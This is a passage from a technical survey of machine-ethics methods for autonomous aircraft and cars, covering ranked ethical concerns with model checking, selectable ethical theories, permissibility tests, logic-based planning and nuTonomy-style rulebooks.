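The agent does not rank all its plans. Dennis and colleagues assume that its ordinary plans are ethical, and those plans comply with the Rules of the Air, aviation's counterpart to traffic law. Ethical ranking starts only when no ordinary plan applies or when the agent has tried those it has without success. Their prototype language, Ethan, then sends the current goal and the relevant concerns to an external planner, which returns new plans and notes the concerns that each might violate. The ranks stay with the agent. (For the experiments the group wrote stand-in planners with fixed answers.)

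In a second aviation example, another aircraft approaches head-on, and the agent turns right, as the rules require. The intruder matches the turn. With no lawful plan left, the agent requests more plans and receives three. Turning left would break the turn-right rule. Returning to base would risk a collision with an aircraft. An emergency landing would risk colliding with an aircraft, colliding with objects on the ground and breaching the minimum height. The agent turns left, but the intruder matches that turn too, so the agent returns to base.

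An aircraft may have time to try one plan after another, but a car approaching a blocked lane usually does not. If its library contains a lawful plan to brake in lane, the car will brake, and if that fails, it will hit the obstacle before it can try another plan. The car never uses the ordering to compare the lawful plan with an unlawful one that might have been better.

### What the proof establishes

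Dennis and colleagues checked their agent by model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that their tool, Agent Java PathFinder, has the advantage of checking the code that the agent will run. The properties use temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", extended with an operator for what the agent believes.

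The group verified four properties of the head-on example, one for each concern. The property for the second concern, φ₂, was:

always (agent believes its plan violates φ₂ → agent believes every untried plan violates φ₂, φ₃ or φ₄).

The other properties have the same form. Together they mean that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every remaining plan violates one at least as serious. During checking, the intruder could appear or vanish at any moment, and each plan could succeed or fail. The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property.

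These four properties check how serious the violated concerns are, but not how many are violated. For example, if turning left has failed, a faulty agent might choose the emergency landing over returning to base, even though the plan order ranks returning to base higher. All four properties would still hold, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Dennis describes later checks that covered every combination of violated concerns.

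Even a complete set of such proofs covers only the agent's reasoning. The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), concludes that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Fisher (2015) makes the more general point that verifying the agent establishes what a system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

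On the runway, for instance, the planner might miss the member of staff. Turning right would then appear to risk only the aircraft, at rank 1, while turning left would still risk the lights, at rank 2. A fully verified agent would turn right and might hit the person. The proof doesn't cover the ranks either. If engineers copied the reversed ranks into both the program and the property, the check would succeed and the aircraft would continue towards the manned aircraft.

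### Violations without degrees

The plan order takes into account which concerns a plan violates, but not how badly. In the blocked lane example, braking and holding speed both violate only the concern for the occupants, so they tie, although braking leads to a gentle impact and holding speed leads to a crash at full speed. Swerving violates that concern and two more, so it comes last whatever ranks the engineer sets. The agent may therefore drive into the obstacle without braking. An engineer could split the concern into "serious harm to occupants" and "minor harm to occupants" and give them different ranks. This would separate braking from holding speed, but the order would still treat all serious harms alike. Rulebooks avoid the problem by using graded violation scores.

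Probability is also lost, because a planner that notes a risk of hitting someone does not record whether the chance is one in two or one in a thousand. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, including Dennis, criticise the earlier plan ordering for assuming that outcomes are certain. Their replacement looks back from each possible outcome and checks whether another action would foreseeably have avoided the violation. It selects the action least likely to be open to that criticism.

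### Five ethical settings for a car

Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted the idea of ranked concerns but objected that the aircraft's policy did not account for how seriously a plan violates each one. They also observed that traffic codes differ between countries and do not always resolve ethical questions. Millan Blanquel developed the alternative in a doctoral thesis, *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (2021). The system has eight concerns, mostly about who or what the car might hit, and the user chooses one of five ethical theories to rank them.

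| Priority | Utilitarian | Distributive justice | Kantian | Altruist | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm fewest people | Least damage to people | People outside | People outside | Passengers |
| 2 | Least damage to people | Harm fewest people | Harm fewest people | Passengers | People outside |
| 3 | Passengers | Passengers | Passengers | Harm fewest people | Harm fewest people |
| 4 | People outside | People outside | Least damage to people | Least damage to people | Least damage to people |
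| 5 | Vehicles with passengers | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 6 | Children or incapacitated people in the car | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 7 | Animals | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 8 | Inanimate objects | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Under the first two theories, passengers and people outside the vehicle count equally, although they have separate rows. "Least damage" concerns how badly any individual is hurt, so it can favour injuring two people over killing one. It comes first under John Rawls's theory of distributive justice, in which people choose as if they did not know which position they would occupy and so have reason to improve the worst one. Millan Blanquel describes these rankings as an engineer's interpretations that need wider discussion among philosophers.

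The system compares crashes by computing a severity score, γ = α + β. The first term, α, depends on the type of crash and comes from American fatality statistics. It is 0.17 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.012 for hitting a parked vehicle. The second term, β, is a penalty of 0.4 if the car cannot avoid pedestrians, 0.3 for vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects. Some of these figures are doubtful. Millan Blanquel's table gives an α of 0.010 for a head-on collision and 0.072 for a rear-end collision, which would make the head-on crash much less severe, but the simulation logs use 0.072 for head-on collisions.

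Millan Blanquel wrote the decision-maker in Jason, a platform for BDI agents, and connected it to a car simulated in MATLAB. The car is travelling at 14 metres per second on a four-lane road when a pedestrian steps out. It always tries to brake first, and if there is too little time, it can turn left, turn right or keep its direction.

| Scenario | Left | Right | Utilitarian and egoist | Distributive justice, Kantian and altruist |
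|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: pedestrian crossing, two passengers | Empty lane | Parked car | Turn left, hit nobody | Turn left, hit nobody |
| II: one pedestrian crossing, another on the right, two passengers | Oncoming lorry | Pedestrian | Keep direction, hit pedestrian | Turn left, hit lorry |
| IIIA: two pedestrians crossing, one passenger | Oncoming lorry | Parked car | Turn right, hit parked car | Turn right, hit parked car |
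| IIIB: one pedestrian crossing, two passengers | Oncoming lorry | Parked car | Keep direction, hit pedestrian | Turn right, hit parked car |

(A table in the thesis gives one passenger in scenario II, but the text and logs point to two. The Kantian log for IIIB prints a left turn, where the text and the summary of results both give right.)

The egoist car swerves in IIIA because the system applies a legal limit that forbids harming two or more people to protect one. With two passengers and one pedestrian, the limit does not apply, and the car prioritises its passengers.

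The utilitarian choice in IIIB is the strangest. The car hits a pedestrian, whom Millan Blanquel assumes it will kill, to spare two passengers a collision with a parked car. The top concern is to harm the fewest people, so two minor injuries outweigh one death, and the severity of the crash plays no part in the comparison. Few utilitarians would accept this, since their theory weighs how much harm each person suffers. The system includes degrees of harm, as its designer wanted, but this setting ranks them too low to affect the choice.

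Part of the disagreement in scenario II comes from different counts of the people affected. The utilitarian setting treats hitting the pedestrian as harm to one person. The distributive-justice log lists three people as affected by the same manoeuvre, because it includes the two passengers, and only two as affected by turning into the lorry. With the distributive-justice count, the utilitarian car would have turned left as well.

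The programs also depart from the ranking table. For distributive justice, the published algorithm multiplies the number of people by the severity score, but in the logs the program adds them. Since a severity score cannot exceed 0.57, the program ranks options by the number of people and uses severity only to break ties, which reverses the top two priorities in the table. The decisions to keep direction are even harder to explain. In scenario II, the published utilitarian algorithm steers to the side where the car can avoid pedestrians, which is the left, and it has no instruction that applies to IIIB. The egoist algorithm selects the lowest severity score when there are at least as many passengers as people outside, yet hitting a pedestrian has the highest score.

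Millan Blanquel concludes that each setting behaved as its ranking requires, but calls for more tests before any real use. The simulations show that changing the setting can change the manoeuvre. They are weaker evidence that the rankings produced the changes, but model checking can detect a mismatch between a ranking and the program meant to follow it.

Letting users choose the setting is contentious too. One objection, reported in the 2020 paper, is that most people would choose egoism, leaving everyone worse off than under a mandatory setting. Millan Blanquel replies in the thesis that the public may reject whatever experts decide, and that people exposed to accidents they did not cause should have some say in how their car responds.

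### An ethical agent that watches the driving

Alves, Dennis and Fisher apply the aircraft work to road junctions in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*. They propose one agent that drives by the traffic rules and a second that monitors it and sends recommendations, which the driving agent may decline. The second agent can recommend breaking a rule while a lawful plan is still available, so ethical reasoning no longer has to wait for the lawful plans to fail.

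The ethical agent gives each plan a value: 10 for keeping other road users safe, 10 for keeping passengers safe, 9 for obeying the traffic rules, −1 for minor damage to the car and −2 for damage to objects around it. Suppose the light is green and a pedestrian is hurrying across. Braking has a value of 10 because it protects the pedestrian, and driving on has a value of 9 because it follows the rule, so the agent recommends braking. Braking at a green light is a minor breach of the rules, but the same comparison would apply to a more serious one.

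With another car close behind, both plans have a value of 10, one for the pedestrian's safety and the other for the passengers'. The agent treats the tie as a dilemma and hands control to the human driver, whereas GenEth would pick either plan. But the pedestrian is already in the road, and as Millan Blanquel points out, a driver may not have time to regain control, understand the situation and react. Alves and colleagues had not yet implemented the design, and planned to verify it with the model checker used for the aircraft.

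### Which properties to verify

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, ask what to try to prove about such systems when people disagree about the right answers. They separate properties of the reasoning mechanism, such as always taking the least unethical option under the chosen theory, from properties used to test whether the engineers chose the right rules. Software engineers call the first check verification and the second validation.

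One example of verification is a robot that compares tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws: protect humans, obey orders, protect yourself. The checker tried every combination of pairwise preferences among two or three tasks. It confirmed that if the robot chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis adds in *Evaluating Machine Ethics* that the preference relations must be transitive. The verification does not assess whether Asimov's laws are good.

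Dennis and Fisher validate the policy by returning to the example of the aircraft that must land. They varied which landing sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft would use a public road only when there was no empty field. For this test, the engineers decided in advance what the aircraft should do and checked the policy against that judgement. This version uses only the four general concerns, so the road and the field with power lines tie because each violates the concern for property, whereas the finer ranks used in 2013 had separated them.

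Asking the people affected by a ranking to approve it may not be enough, as Dennis and Fisher show with a mistake of their own, a smart home that would not evacuate during a fire. It ran on Juno, a system that Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) built in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* so that model checking could confirm respect for stakeholders' key values in every context. The home followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Having the lights on counted as −1, because it used electricity, and people's safety counted as +10. In the dark, people needed the lights to get out safely, so the principle ruled out the evacuation. Each value looked reasonable by itself, but the developers had missed what they implied together. Checking that the home always evacuates in a fire exposes the problem.

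No agreed set of such checks exists for cars. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan find that the field has no accepted standard for comparing systems and has concentrated on dilemmas at the expense of basic moral competence. One question of basic competence they raise is whether an autonomous vehicle will sacrifice safety to arrive sooner. An agent that ranks plans ethically only after its ordinary plans have failed never applies its ethical policy to that choice.

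## Ruling out plans before ranking them

The aircraft agent ranks plans only when it has no lawful ones left. Other researchers first test every plan for permissibility. Some then rank the plans that pass, while others stop there. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give a driving example in which the test alone settles the choice. Hooker and Kim had criticised GenEth for relying on ethicists' intuitions. Their alternative is to derive principles from what it means to act for a reason.

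### Braking with a car close behind

A pedestrian runs in front of a fast-moving car. If the driver brakes hard, the car will miss the pedestrian, but a car following closely might hit the first car from behind. If the driver does not brake, the pedestrian is certain to be killed or seriously injured.

Kim and colleagues describe each option as an action plan, which pairs an action with the agent's reasons for it. The notation C ⇒ₐ A means that agent *a* regards C as justifying A. For an autonomous vehicle, the agent is the designer of the software. The two plans are:

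- Brake: (C₁ ∧ C₂) ⇒ₐ A₁
- Do not brake: (C₁ ∧ C₂) ⇒ₐ ¬A₁

C₁ is "pedestrian *b* is dashing in front of *a*'s car", C₂ is "another car is closely following *a*'s car" and A₁ is "*a* will immediately slam on the brake". The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

Under the principle of respect for autonomy, an agent must not adopt a plan if reason compels the agent to believe that it is inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Serious injury is an extreme violation because it interferes with many of the victim's plans. The argument for the principle is that an agent who overrides another person's plans for certain reasons must accept those reasons as valid for everybody, including anyone who would use them to override the agent's own plans. The agent would then be deciding against plans that the agent has already decided to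 carry out.

Agent *a*'s plan C ⇒ₐ A is consistent with *b*'s plan C′ ⇒_b A′ when:

◇ₐP(A ∧ A′) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C ∧ C′)

P(S) means that S is physically possible, ◇ₐS means that *a* can rationally believe S, and □ₐS means that rationality requires *a* to believe S. A plan therefore passes if *a* can rationally believe either that both actions could happen or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together.

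The pedestrian has many plans that death or serious injury would prevent. Let C₃ ⇒_b A₂ be one of them, and let C₄ ⇒_c A₃ be a similar plan of *c*, the driver behind. (The 2019 paper once prints *c*'s plan with C₃, but the test itself uses C₄.)

Braking is consistent with *c*'s plan if ◇ₐP(A₁ ∧ A₃) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₄). It meets this condition because the first disjunct is true, since the driver can rationally believe that braking might not cause a collision, even if a collision is likely.

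Not braking is consistent with *b*'s plan if ◇ₐP(¬A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃). Not braking fails this test because both halves are false. The first is false because the driver cannot believe that the pedestrian will be unharmed. The second is false because nothing about running into the road rules out the pedestrian's reasons for the other plan.

Only one plan survives, so the driver should brake. Kim and colleagues do not rank the plans or apply any other principle.

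### The beliefs behind the result

The result depends on three factual beliefs: that braking might not cause a collision, that not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, and that everyone's reasons can hold at the same time. Kim and colleagues say there is little point in surveying drivers here because physics determines the answer.

The first two beliefs set very different standards. Braking would pass if it had a 1% chance of avoiding the car behind, but not braking would also pass if the pedestrian had a 1% chance of jumping clear. A car's sensors and predictions rarely justify certainty, so a test that rules out a plan only when interference is certain would allow much dangerous driving. A designer could set a risk tolerance instead, but the autonomy test does not include one.

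The plan "do not brake" covers every alternative to braking, including swerving around a pedestrian. Swerving might injure nobody, so it should be a separate plan with its own test.

Whether a manoeuvre passes the autonomy test also depends on how other people's reasons are worded. Kim and colleagues imagine someone who plans to cross the street to a bus stop provided no cars are coming. Pulling that person out of the path of an unnoticed car does not violate their autonomy, because their plan did not apply while a car was coming. In the blocked-lane case, swerving would force an oncoming driver to brake hard or leave the road. If that driver plans simply to carry on, swerving conflicts with the plan and fails the test. If the driver plans to carry on unless another car has to come round an obstacle, the driver's reasons for carrying on and the ego vehicle's reasons for swerving cannot apply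 together, so swerving passes. The ego vehicle cannot observe which plan the driver has.

### Generalisation, then utility

Kim and colleagues add two more tests. Under the generalisation principle, agents must be able to believe that their reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

One example is an ambulance that uses its siren and lights whenever they would shorten the journey, emergency or not. If every ambulance did this and other drivers began to ignore sirens, the siren would no longer shorten the journey, so the plan fails. The principle determines what to test, but finding the result requires evidence about how drivers would respond.

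Preference matters only in the third test, which requires a plan to create at least as much total expected utility as any other available plan that is generalisable and respects autonomy. For instance, a driver who wants to join a main road could push into the traffic or wait for a gap. Waiting has the higher utility where nobody expects cars to push in, but pushing in can be acceptable where drivers allow for it. A plan that fails either of the first two tests is excluded from this comparison, however large its expected benefit.

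In the journal version, *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) call these formulas test propositions and suggest using machine learning to estimate whether they are true. The formulas use the notation of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, but the paper doesn't define rules of inference or a formal semantics. A programmer would have to supply both before a computer could prove anything about a plan. The paper includes worked examples and some remarks on implementation, but no experiment.

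### Judging a sequence of actions

In planning software, a plan is a sequence of actions, and a plan may break a norm partway through. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) gives three tests for plans. Under act-deontology, a plan is permissible if it contains no inherently bad action. Under utilitarianism, it must end in one of the best reachable states. Under a do-no-harm principle, it must not cause any bad fact that holds at the end. Software can check conditions like these by model checking, the method behind the aircraft proofs. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) uses this approach to explain verdicts, for example by identifying a lie as the reason a plan is impermissible.

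The second and third tests depend only on the final state. A car that crosses a double line, passes an obstacle and returns to its lane may finish in the same state as one that never crossed. Act-deontology can detect the crossing, but it rejects the whole plan regardless of why the car crossed.

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, state values in linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change from one state to the next. G means "from now on" and X means "in the next state", so "never cross the line" becomes G ¬over_line. A designer who accepts brief crossings could write G(over_line → X ¬over_line), which requires the car to be back in its lane in the next state.

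The group, based in Toulouse, sorts values into priority levels Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on. Sat(Ωₖ, π) is the set of values at level k that plan π satisfies. Plan π₂ is at least as good as plan π₁, written π₁ ⪯ π₂, if either of these holds:

1. At some level k, Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) is a proper subset of Sat(Ωₖ, π₂), and the two plans satisfy the same values at every higher-priority level.
2. The two plans satisfy the same values at every level.

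The agent's desires, such as arriving on time, form another set. A number μ, which the group calls the degree of morality, determines that set's level. A lower μ gives desires a higher priority.

The group's own example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and can either ask people to move or sound a horn. A car stuck behind a double-parked van has a similar choice. It can wait for the van to leave and then drive on, or cross the double line and return to its lane.

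| Set | Formula | Wait, then drive on | Cross, then return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ω₁ | G ¬danger | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Ω₂ | G ¬over_line | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Desires | F past_van | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Desires | F (past_van ∧ ¬delayed) | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

With μ = 3, desires are compared last. The plans are equally dangerous, so the car waits to avoid crossing the line. With μ = 2, desires are compared before the line, so the car crosses. If another car is approaching and crossing becomes dangerous, the car waits under either setting, because danger is compared first. With μ = 1, desires come before danger, so the car would still cross. Grandi and colleagues advise restricting μ so that a robot's goals cannot override safety.

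This framework has no separate test of permissibility, but its top level works like one when some plan satisfies every value there, because any plan that misses one of those values ranks lower. Below that level, the rule can leave two plans incomparable. If each satisfies a value at the same level that the other misses, neither plan's set of satisfied values contains the other's, and lower levels cannot decide between them. Grandi and colleagues also define a version that counts satisfied values, much as the aircraft agent counts violations. This version removes the incomparability by treating all values at a level as interchangeable.

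Comparing two given plans is computationally easy, but finding out whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. A car that chooses from a short list of candidate trajectories only has to make the comparisons. The model also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain, that the environment is known and that nothing in it moves unless the agent acts, and these assumptions are harder to meet on a road. Like the aircraft's plan order, the system is also less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees, as Grandi and colleagues acknowledge.

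### Selecting from a set of plans

Some principles cannot be applied to one plan at a time. Utilitarianism requires the best available outcome, and no one can tell whether an outcome is the best without knowing the alternatives. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, therefore define an ethical principle as a selection function. It takes a starting situation s₀ and a set Π of plans that are possible to carry out and reach an acceptable goal, and returns the permissible ones. For utilitarianism:

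EP(Π, s₀) = {π ∈ Π | goodness(π) ≥ goodness(π′) for all π′ ∈ Π}

They write their principles in the situation calculus, a logic that represents a situation as the history of actions leading to it.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | No available plan ends in a better state |
| Hedonism | It ends in a better state than the starting one |
| No New Harm | Any harm it adds would be present after every available plan |
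| Remove Harm | Any existing harm it leaves would remain after every available plan |
| Harm Avoidance | Any harm present at the end would be present after every available plan |

Only hedonism, as they define it, can be applied to a plan without considering the other plans. The three harm principles require the full set of plans to determine which harms are avoidable.

The running example is a robot in a burning building. It can put out the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, in various orders. The employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them at once, and the damage to the building grows until the fire is out. Maximising safety alone permits every plan that begins with evacuation. To take the building into account, Limarga and colleagues apply utilitarianism again to the remaining plans, with damage as the measure. That leaves evacuating and then putting out the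 fire, with or without a call afterwards. Repeated selection produces a lexicographic order, with safety first and damage as the tie-breaker.

To evaluate the principles, the researchers defined fifteen properties, some from voting theory, and proved which properties each principle has. This confirms, for example, that the researchers' version of utilitarianism never permits a plan when a better one is available. The proofs do not determine which principle suits a car. The harm principles also ignore degrees of harm, because they treat each outcome as either harmful or not.

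### Double effect as a filter

Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, computer scientists in Paris, wrote ethical principles in answer set programming. A programmer states rules, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them, known as answer sets or stable models. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015), the principle is the doctrine of double effect, which permits an action with both good and bad effects if it meets four conditions:

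1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad one.

The test case is the trolley problem, which involves a train rather than a car. A train is heading for five workers. The agent can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, or push an onlooker in front of it, which will kill the onlooker and stop the train. Either action kills one person and saves the five workers, but only the onlooker's death helps save them.

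To detect this, the program traces which events cause or prevent others. It treats the second and third conditions as one, on the grounds that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. An action is impermissible if, for example, it causes a bad event that prevents another bad event. Pushing fits this pattern, so the solver returns one stable model, in which the agent throws the switch. If the numbers of people on the two tracks are reversed, switching fails the fourth condition.

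Suppose a car's brakes have failed and it is heading for a crowd. Steering away and hitting an occupied car that happens to be in the way could pass, because the collision is a side effect, but ramming an occupied car in order to stop could not, because the collision is the means of saving the crowd. If several manoeuvres pass, the solver returns a stable model for each and does not rank them.

The later paper *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) separates the facts and causes of a situation from theories of what is good and what is right, so that a programmer can change one and keep the rest. It encodes eight principles and applies them to a medical case. Of every 100 patients, treatment Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of Gamma's cures depend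 on organs from the patients it kills.

| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Least bad worst consequence | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Benefits outweigh costs | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Rule utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
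| Code of conduct: do not kill | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kant: people as ends | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Under double effect, Alpha is impermissible because it kills more people than it cures, and Gamma is impermissible because the deaths are the means to the cures. Under act utilitarianism, the choice is Gamma if the doctor aims to be helpful, but Alpha, which kills the fewest people, if the aim is to respect the right to life. Some of the principles compare actions internally, but all of them return only whether an action is permissible. The program assesses only single actions, and Berreby and colleagues left plans with several actions to future work.

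The Kantian rule, as coded, would not work in traffic. It forbids any action that affects people in a way that is not its aim, so a car could not slow down if doing so would delay the driver behind.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, offer another way to use the doctrine, as a layer that checks the output of an existing system. They sketch how to attach this layer to a standard planner, which would suit a manufacturer that did not want to rebuild its vehicle's planning software.

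Berreby and colleagues chose a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, because ethical judgements often change when circumstances do. Hooker (2024), in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, replies that this is unnecessary because a test proposition already accounts for context through the agent's reasons, and needs to state only the outcome of the reasoning, not the process. The choice affects safety because the 2017 program treats an action as permissible unless it can show that the action is impermissible. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the program may by default permit the manoeuvre that would hit the cyclist. Kim and colleagues' autonomy test has a similar gap, because it can protect only the people the agent knows about.

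### When no plan passes

In a variant of the pedestrian example, the car behind is now so close that braking is certain to injure the two people in it. Not braking is still certain to kill the pedestrian.

In a trolley dilemma, Kim and colleagues' tests reject both plans, since each is certain to interfere with somebody else's plans. The utility test cannot choose between them, because it compares a plan only with alternatives that passed the other tests, and neither did. Kim and colleagues point out that their original scene is not a trolley dilemma, because braking does not necessarily cause an accident.

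Grandi and colleagues call a situation a moral conflict when no plan satisfies every value. They resolve it by setting aside as few values as possible so that some plan satisfies the rest. If "do not harm the pedestrian" and "do not harm the people behind" have the same priority level, the car can drop either, and the two plans are incomparable. Without priority levels, Grandi and colleagues observe, both options would be acceptable for a robot that had to choose between killing someone and leaving a door open. If avoiding deaths has its own level at the top, the car brakes.

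Limarga and colleagues' principles give different results. Utilitarianism selects braking if the designer's measure of goodness counts one death as worse than two minor injuries. No New Harm and Harm Avoidance select neither plan, because each plan causes a harm that the other avoids. Hedonism also selects neither, because neither improves on the starting state. Remove Harm permits both, since nobody was hurt at the start.

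Double effect in the 2015 program rejects braking because it compares numbers of people, regardless of how badly they are hurt, and braking injures two to save one. If braking is the only action on the list, the program has no stable model. If the programmer adds "keep going" as an action, that action passes, because the rules weigh bad effects against good ones and keeping going has only bad ones. The 2017 version fixes this by forbidding any action whose effects are negative overall. It counts only the events that an action causes, so with equal weights braking scores −2, keeping going scores −1, and double effect forbids both.

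Limarga and colleagues accept that a principle may rule out every plan, since a true dilemma may have no appropriate one. A moving car left without a plan may continue towards the pedestrian.

The harm principles also become unreliable in this situation. If the planner fails to generate the braking plan, the only plan left is to keep going and hit the pedestrian. Every available plan then results in that harm, so No New Harm permits it. Limarga and colleagues' results imply that removing rejected plans can have this effect only when no plan passed to begin with.

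Some designers avoid empty results by deriving permissibility from an ordering. A designer could instead keep the filter and add a fallback. Of the five selection functions, only utilitarianism always returns at least one plan from a finite list, so the designer could apply Harm Avoidance first and then, if no plan passes, apply utilitarianism to the original list. The car would then brake for the pedestrian, provided the planner had included braking and the measure of goodness gave enough weight to a death.

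## Rulebooks: ordering traffic rules by priority

A rulebook uses a single ranking both to reject plans and to handle cases in which no plan passes, whereas a filter with a fallback needs separate criteria for each. Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at the self-driving car company nuTonomy to bring traffic law, ethics, liability and local driving habits into one specification. Engineers score how badly an outcome breaks each rule and rank the rules by priority. The scores and priorities together determine which outcomes are better.

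### Scoring violations

An outcome includes the movements of the ego vehicle and of everyone around it. A rule is any function *r* that gives each outcome a violation score of zero or more. An engineer can write it, or a program can learn it from driving data.

The score matters most when the car has to break the rule. Suppose a speed-limit rule gives a score of 0 if the car stays below 45 km/h and 1 otherwise. A car that must exceed the limit then scores 1 at either 46 km/h or 90, so the rule provides no reason to choose the lower speed. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess speed. These two scores can rank manoeuvres differently. If overtaking takes 10 seconds at 50 km/h or 4 seconds at 80 km/h, the faster pass violates the rule less by the first score (4 against 10) but more by the second (140 against 50).

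For collisions with people, they propose measuring the violation by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This gives a reason to brake even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone, which the aircraft agent's plan order did not.

### From ranked rules to ranked outcomes

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder of priority. One rule may rank above another, two rules may share a rank, or the rulebook may leave them unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if:

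for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

This relation is a preorder. Every outcome is at least as good as itself, since it never does worse than itself on any rule. The relation is also transitive. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x does worse than z on some rule r. Among the rules at or above r, take a highest one on which the three outcomes do not all score the same. On that rule, x cannot do worse than y, because x would then have to do better than y on a still higher rule, and they score the same on all of those. For the same reason, y cannot do worse than z. So x does better than z on that rule, which must rank above r because x does worse than z on r. Every rule on which x does worse than z therefore has a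 higher rule on which x does better, so x is at least as good as z.

If the rules are fully ranked, the highest-ranked rule on which two outcomes differ settles the comparison, so the order is lexicographic. If the rulebook sets no priorities, x must score no higher than y on every rule to count as at least as good as y, which is the cautious test introduced earlier. Most rulebooks set some priorities but don't fully rank the rules.

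The definition treats two rules of equal rank just like two rules that are not ranked against each other, since in both cases a gain on one rule cannot make up for a loss on the other. Two outcomes tie only if they have the same score on every rule.

### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane and four trajectories. Trajectory *a* ends at the obstacle. Trajectory *b* squeezes past without leaving the lane. Trajectories *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary and leave a wider gap, and *d* is longer than *c*.

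| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance from the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |

The first rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, with neither ranked above the other. Trajectory *a* is worse than all the others because it is the only one that breaks the top rule. Trajectories *c* and *d* differ only in length, so *c* is preferred because it is shorter.

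Trajectory *b* is incomparable with both *c* and *d*. It does worse than *c* on clearance, and the only rule above clearance is blockage, on which they score the same. That tie also means blockage cannot compensate for *c* doing worse than *b* on lane keeping. Trajectories *b* and *c* are both maximal, so the specification allows either.

Ranking the two middle rules determines which manoeuvre the car chooses. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the boundary. Censi and colleagues regard the missing ranking in the first rulebook as useful because it leaves the choice to the implementation where there is no reason to specify one.

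### Adding detail without reversing earlier decisions

Their planner needs a total order, so developers refine the rulebook until no gaps remain. They can do so with three operations:

- **Priority refinement** adds a priority between two rules, as in the example.
- **Aggregation** replaces rules of equal rank with one combined rule. The combined score must rise whenever either original score rises and the other stays the same. A sum with positive weights meets this condition.
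- **Augmentation** adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Censi and colleagues prove that if x was strictly better than y before any of these operations, x is still strictly better afterwards. Priority refinement and aggregation also preserve ties. Augmentation can break a tie, because outcomes that scored the same on all the old rules may score differently on the new one.

The guarantee matters if a regulator sets part of a rulebook and manufacturers fill in the rest. A manufacturer that uses only these operations can settle questions the regulator left open but cannot reverse the regulator's preferences. Censi and colleagues also imagine an international rulebook that countries adapt to local law.

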